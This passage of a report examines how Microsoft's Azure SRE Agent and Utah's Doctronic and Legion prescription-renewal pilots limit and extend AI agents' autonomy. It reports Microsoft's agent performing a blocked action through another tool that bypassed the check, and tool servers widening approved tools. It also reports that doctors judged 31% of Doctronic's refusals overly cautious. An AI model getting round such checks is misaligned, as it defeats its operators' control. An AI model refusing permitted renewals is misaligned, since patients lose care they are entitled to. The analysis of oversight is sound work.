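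None of this would have stopped the agent from shutting down the virtual machine, because it had permission to do so. Microsoft now lets the agent read data without approval, requires approval before it changes anything, and doesn't let it delete anything. Microsoft considers this safe but crude, because restarting a test machine needs the same approval as restarting a critical one.

Microsoft is building a separate checker that assesses the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Low-risk changes with up-to-date evidence could then proceed without human approval, while requests missing a safety check would go to a person. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design.

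Moving the controls outside the agent didn't close every gap. Microsoft found that the agent could still perform a blocked action through another tool that bypassed the check. It also found that a server providing tools to the agent could expand what those tools did after Microsoft had approved them. The same thing could happen to the refund shop if a supplier's update added gift cards to a payment tool that staff had approved only for refunds. The shop should repeat its tests after every tool update and try each route to a forbidden action.

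#### What Microsoft's figures count

Microsoft's published figures measure how much work the agent does. *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026) reported in March 2026 that Microsoft had deployed more than 1,300 agents, which had mitigated over 35,000 incidents and were saving more than 20,000 engineering hours a month. Another Microsoft post also reports over 35,000 incidents, handled "autonomously" in nine months, but puts the total time saved at more than 50,000 hours, or about 5,600 a month. Both estimates could be right if the savings grew quickly or the two posts counted them differently.

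Microsoft (2026) reports that by August the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. That share is hard to reconcile with a rule that every change needs approval. Many of the incidents may have needed no change, such as false alarms, or some services may have had looser rules. "Up to" may also refer to the service with the best result.

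Microsoft doesn't explain the difference or report how many of those incidents the agent resolved correctly, so the 50% figure is poor evidence for letting an agent make changes alone.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's agent renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Only licensed professionals may normally do this, but Utah can suspend some of its rules to test an AI system. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. The service launched in January 2026.

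The agent may renew only drugs on a fixed list, which excludes controlled substances. It can't start a new treatment or change an existing one. These limits would make good invariants, because a program can compare each renewal with the list and the patient's previous prescription. The agent must also pass clinically complex cases to a doctor, but that rule can't be an invariant if the agent decides which cases are complex.

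The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later renewals | A sample of 5% to 10% each month |

It lists what to measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no numerical threshold for moving on. Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, whose agent renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set thresholds. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the agent's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first threshold allows four disagreements, which is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%.

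Legion's agent must stop and call in a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. Handing over a case is safe only if someone is available to deal with it, and with an eight-hour working day, 24 business hours could mean three working days, a long wait for a suicidal patient.

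#### Doctronic's first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate.

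The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected. This second review could raise the agent's score but never lower it. The rise from 91% to 97% means second doctors overruled about two-thirds of the objections. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, although the state has started an independent one.

The agent declined to renew the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 69% of the refusals it passed on for clinical reasons and considered the remaining 31% overly cautious. Publishing both kinds of disagreement is useful because an agent that refused every difficult case could otherwise appear very accurate.

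Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The 91% figure would then apply to an older version, so doctors would need to review a new set of decisions.

Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's threshold of more than 98%. This doesn't prove that Doctronic's agent is unsafe, since it handles a much wider range of drugs and two competent doctors can disagree about a case. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every prescription in advance.

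*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) also points out that high agreement with doctors doesn't show that automated renewals prevent harmful drug effects over time. Doctronic's sandbox agreement requires it to report any harm it learns about, but it may never learn about a side effect if the patient goes to another clinic.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its own assessment in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic analyzed the disagreements between its agent and doctors and rated the risk they posed as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence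 that the service benefited patients.

#### Who decides when the agent may do more

The state decides whether the pilot moves to the next phase and can change or cancel it, so the company that wants more autonomy for its agent is separate from the organisation that grants it. There was still a dispute over who should have a say. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot.

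The state refused the next day because a doctor still had to approve every renewal, as the Utah Department of Commerce explained in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The department also said doctors had reviewed the plan before launch and that the agent must show consistent safety before phase two could begin. Perrone reports that none of the five people overseeing the pilot was a doctor. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

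The requirements for phase two are also uncertain. The agreement calls for doctors to review every decision for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so both accounts could be right at different times. If doctors checked only 10% of the same cases, they would have to judge whether phase three was safe from about 100 patients' renewals.

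Utah is extending its tests to other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Nolla and August AI alongside those of Doctronic and Legion. Nolla's pilot includes initial prescriptions for acne, according to Yesil. Diagnosing a condition and choosing a drug is a different action class from renewing a drug a doctor has already chosen, so Doctronic's results are weak evidence for allowing initial prescriptions.

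### How the cases compare

| | Google's AI Operator | Azure SRE Agent | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measure | Exact match with verified fixes, and whether the alert clears | No published measure of correct decisions | Doctors' agreement with the agent |
| Published target | None | None | None, though Legion's agreement has 98% and 99% |
| Main limits | Checks by Actus before each action | Isolation, restricted credentials, approval for changes and a ban on deletion | A fixed drug list, with no new or changed treatments |
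| Who authorises more autonomy | Not stated | Administrators can approve or delegate high-privilege actions | The state |
| Published failures | One misdiagnosed incident, no rates | Four mistakes and two gaps in enforcement, no rates | Rates of disagreement, and possible weaknesses under attack |

Microsoft relies mainly on invariants. Its agent can't delete anything or obtain a real credential, no matter how well it has performed. Google combines similar checks with a measure of whether the agent chose the right fix. Utah's pilot depends most on human review. Only Doctronic's published results, among those covered here, allow an outsider to estimate how often the agent was wrong.

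None of the three accounts describes an agent that gains or loses autonomy according to its own error budget. Google comes closest, but it uses the service's error budget to assess individual actions. These accounts fit the finding by Telukunta and colleagues that all 35 public deployments they examined were at the lowest level of their maturity scale.

The companies also disclose different information about failures. Microsoft explains how its agent went wrong, which helps other organisations look for the same faults, but does not say how often this happened. Doctronic reports how often doctors disagreed, without identifying which mistakes could have harmed a patient. Google and Microsoft could choose what to disclose, and a company whose agent had caused serious damage would have less reason to write about it. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports that include complaints and known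 harm, which makes bad results harder to leave out, even though its own doctors supplied the first figures.
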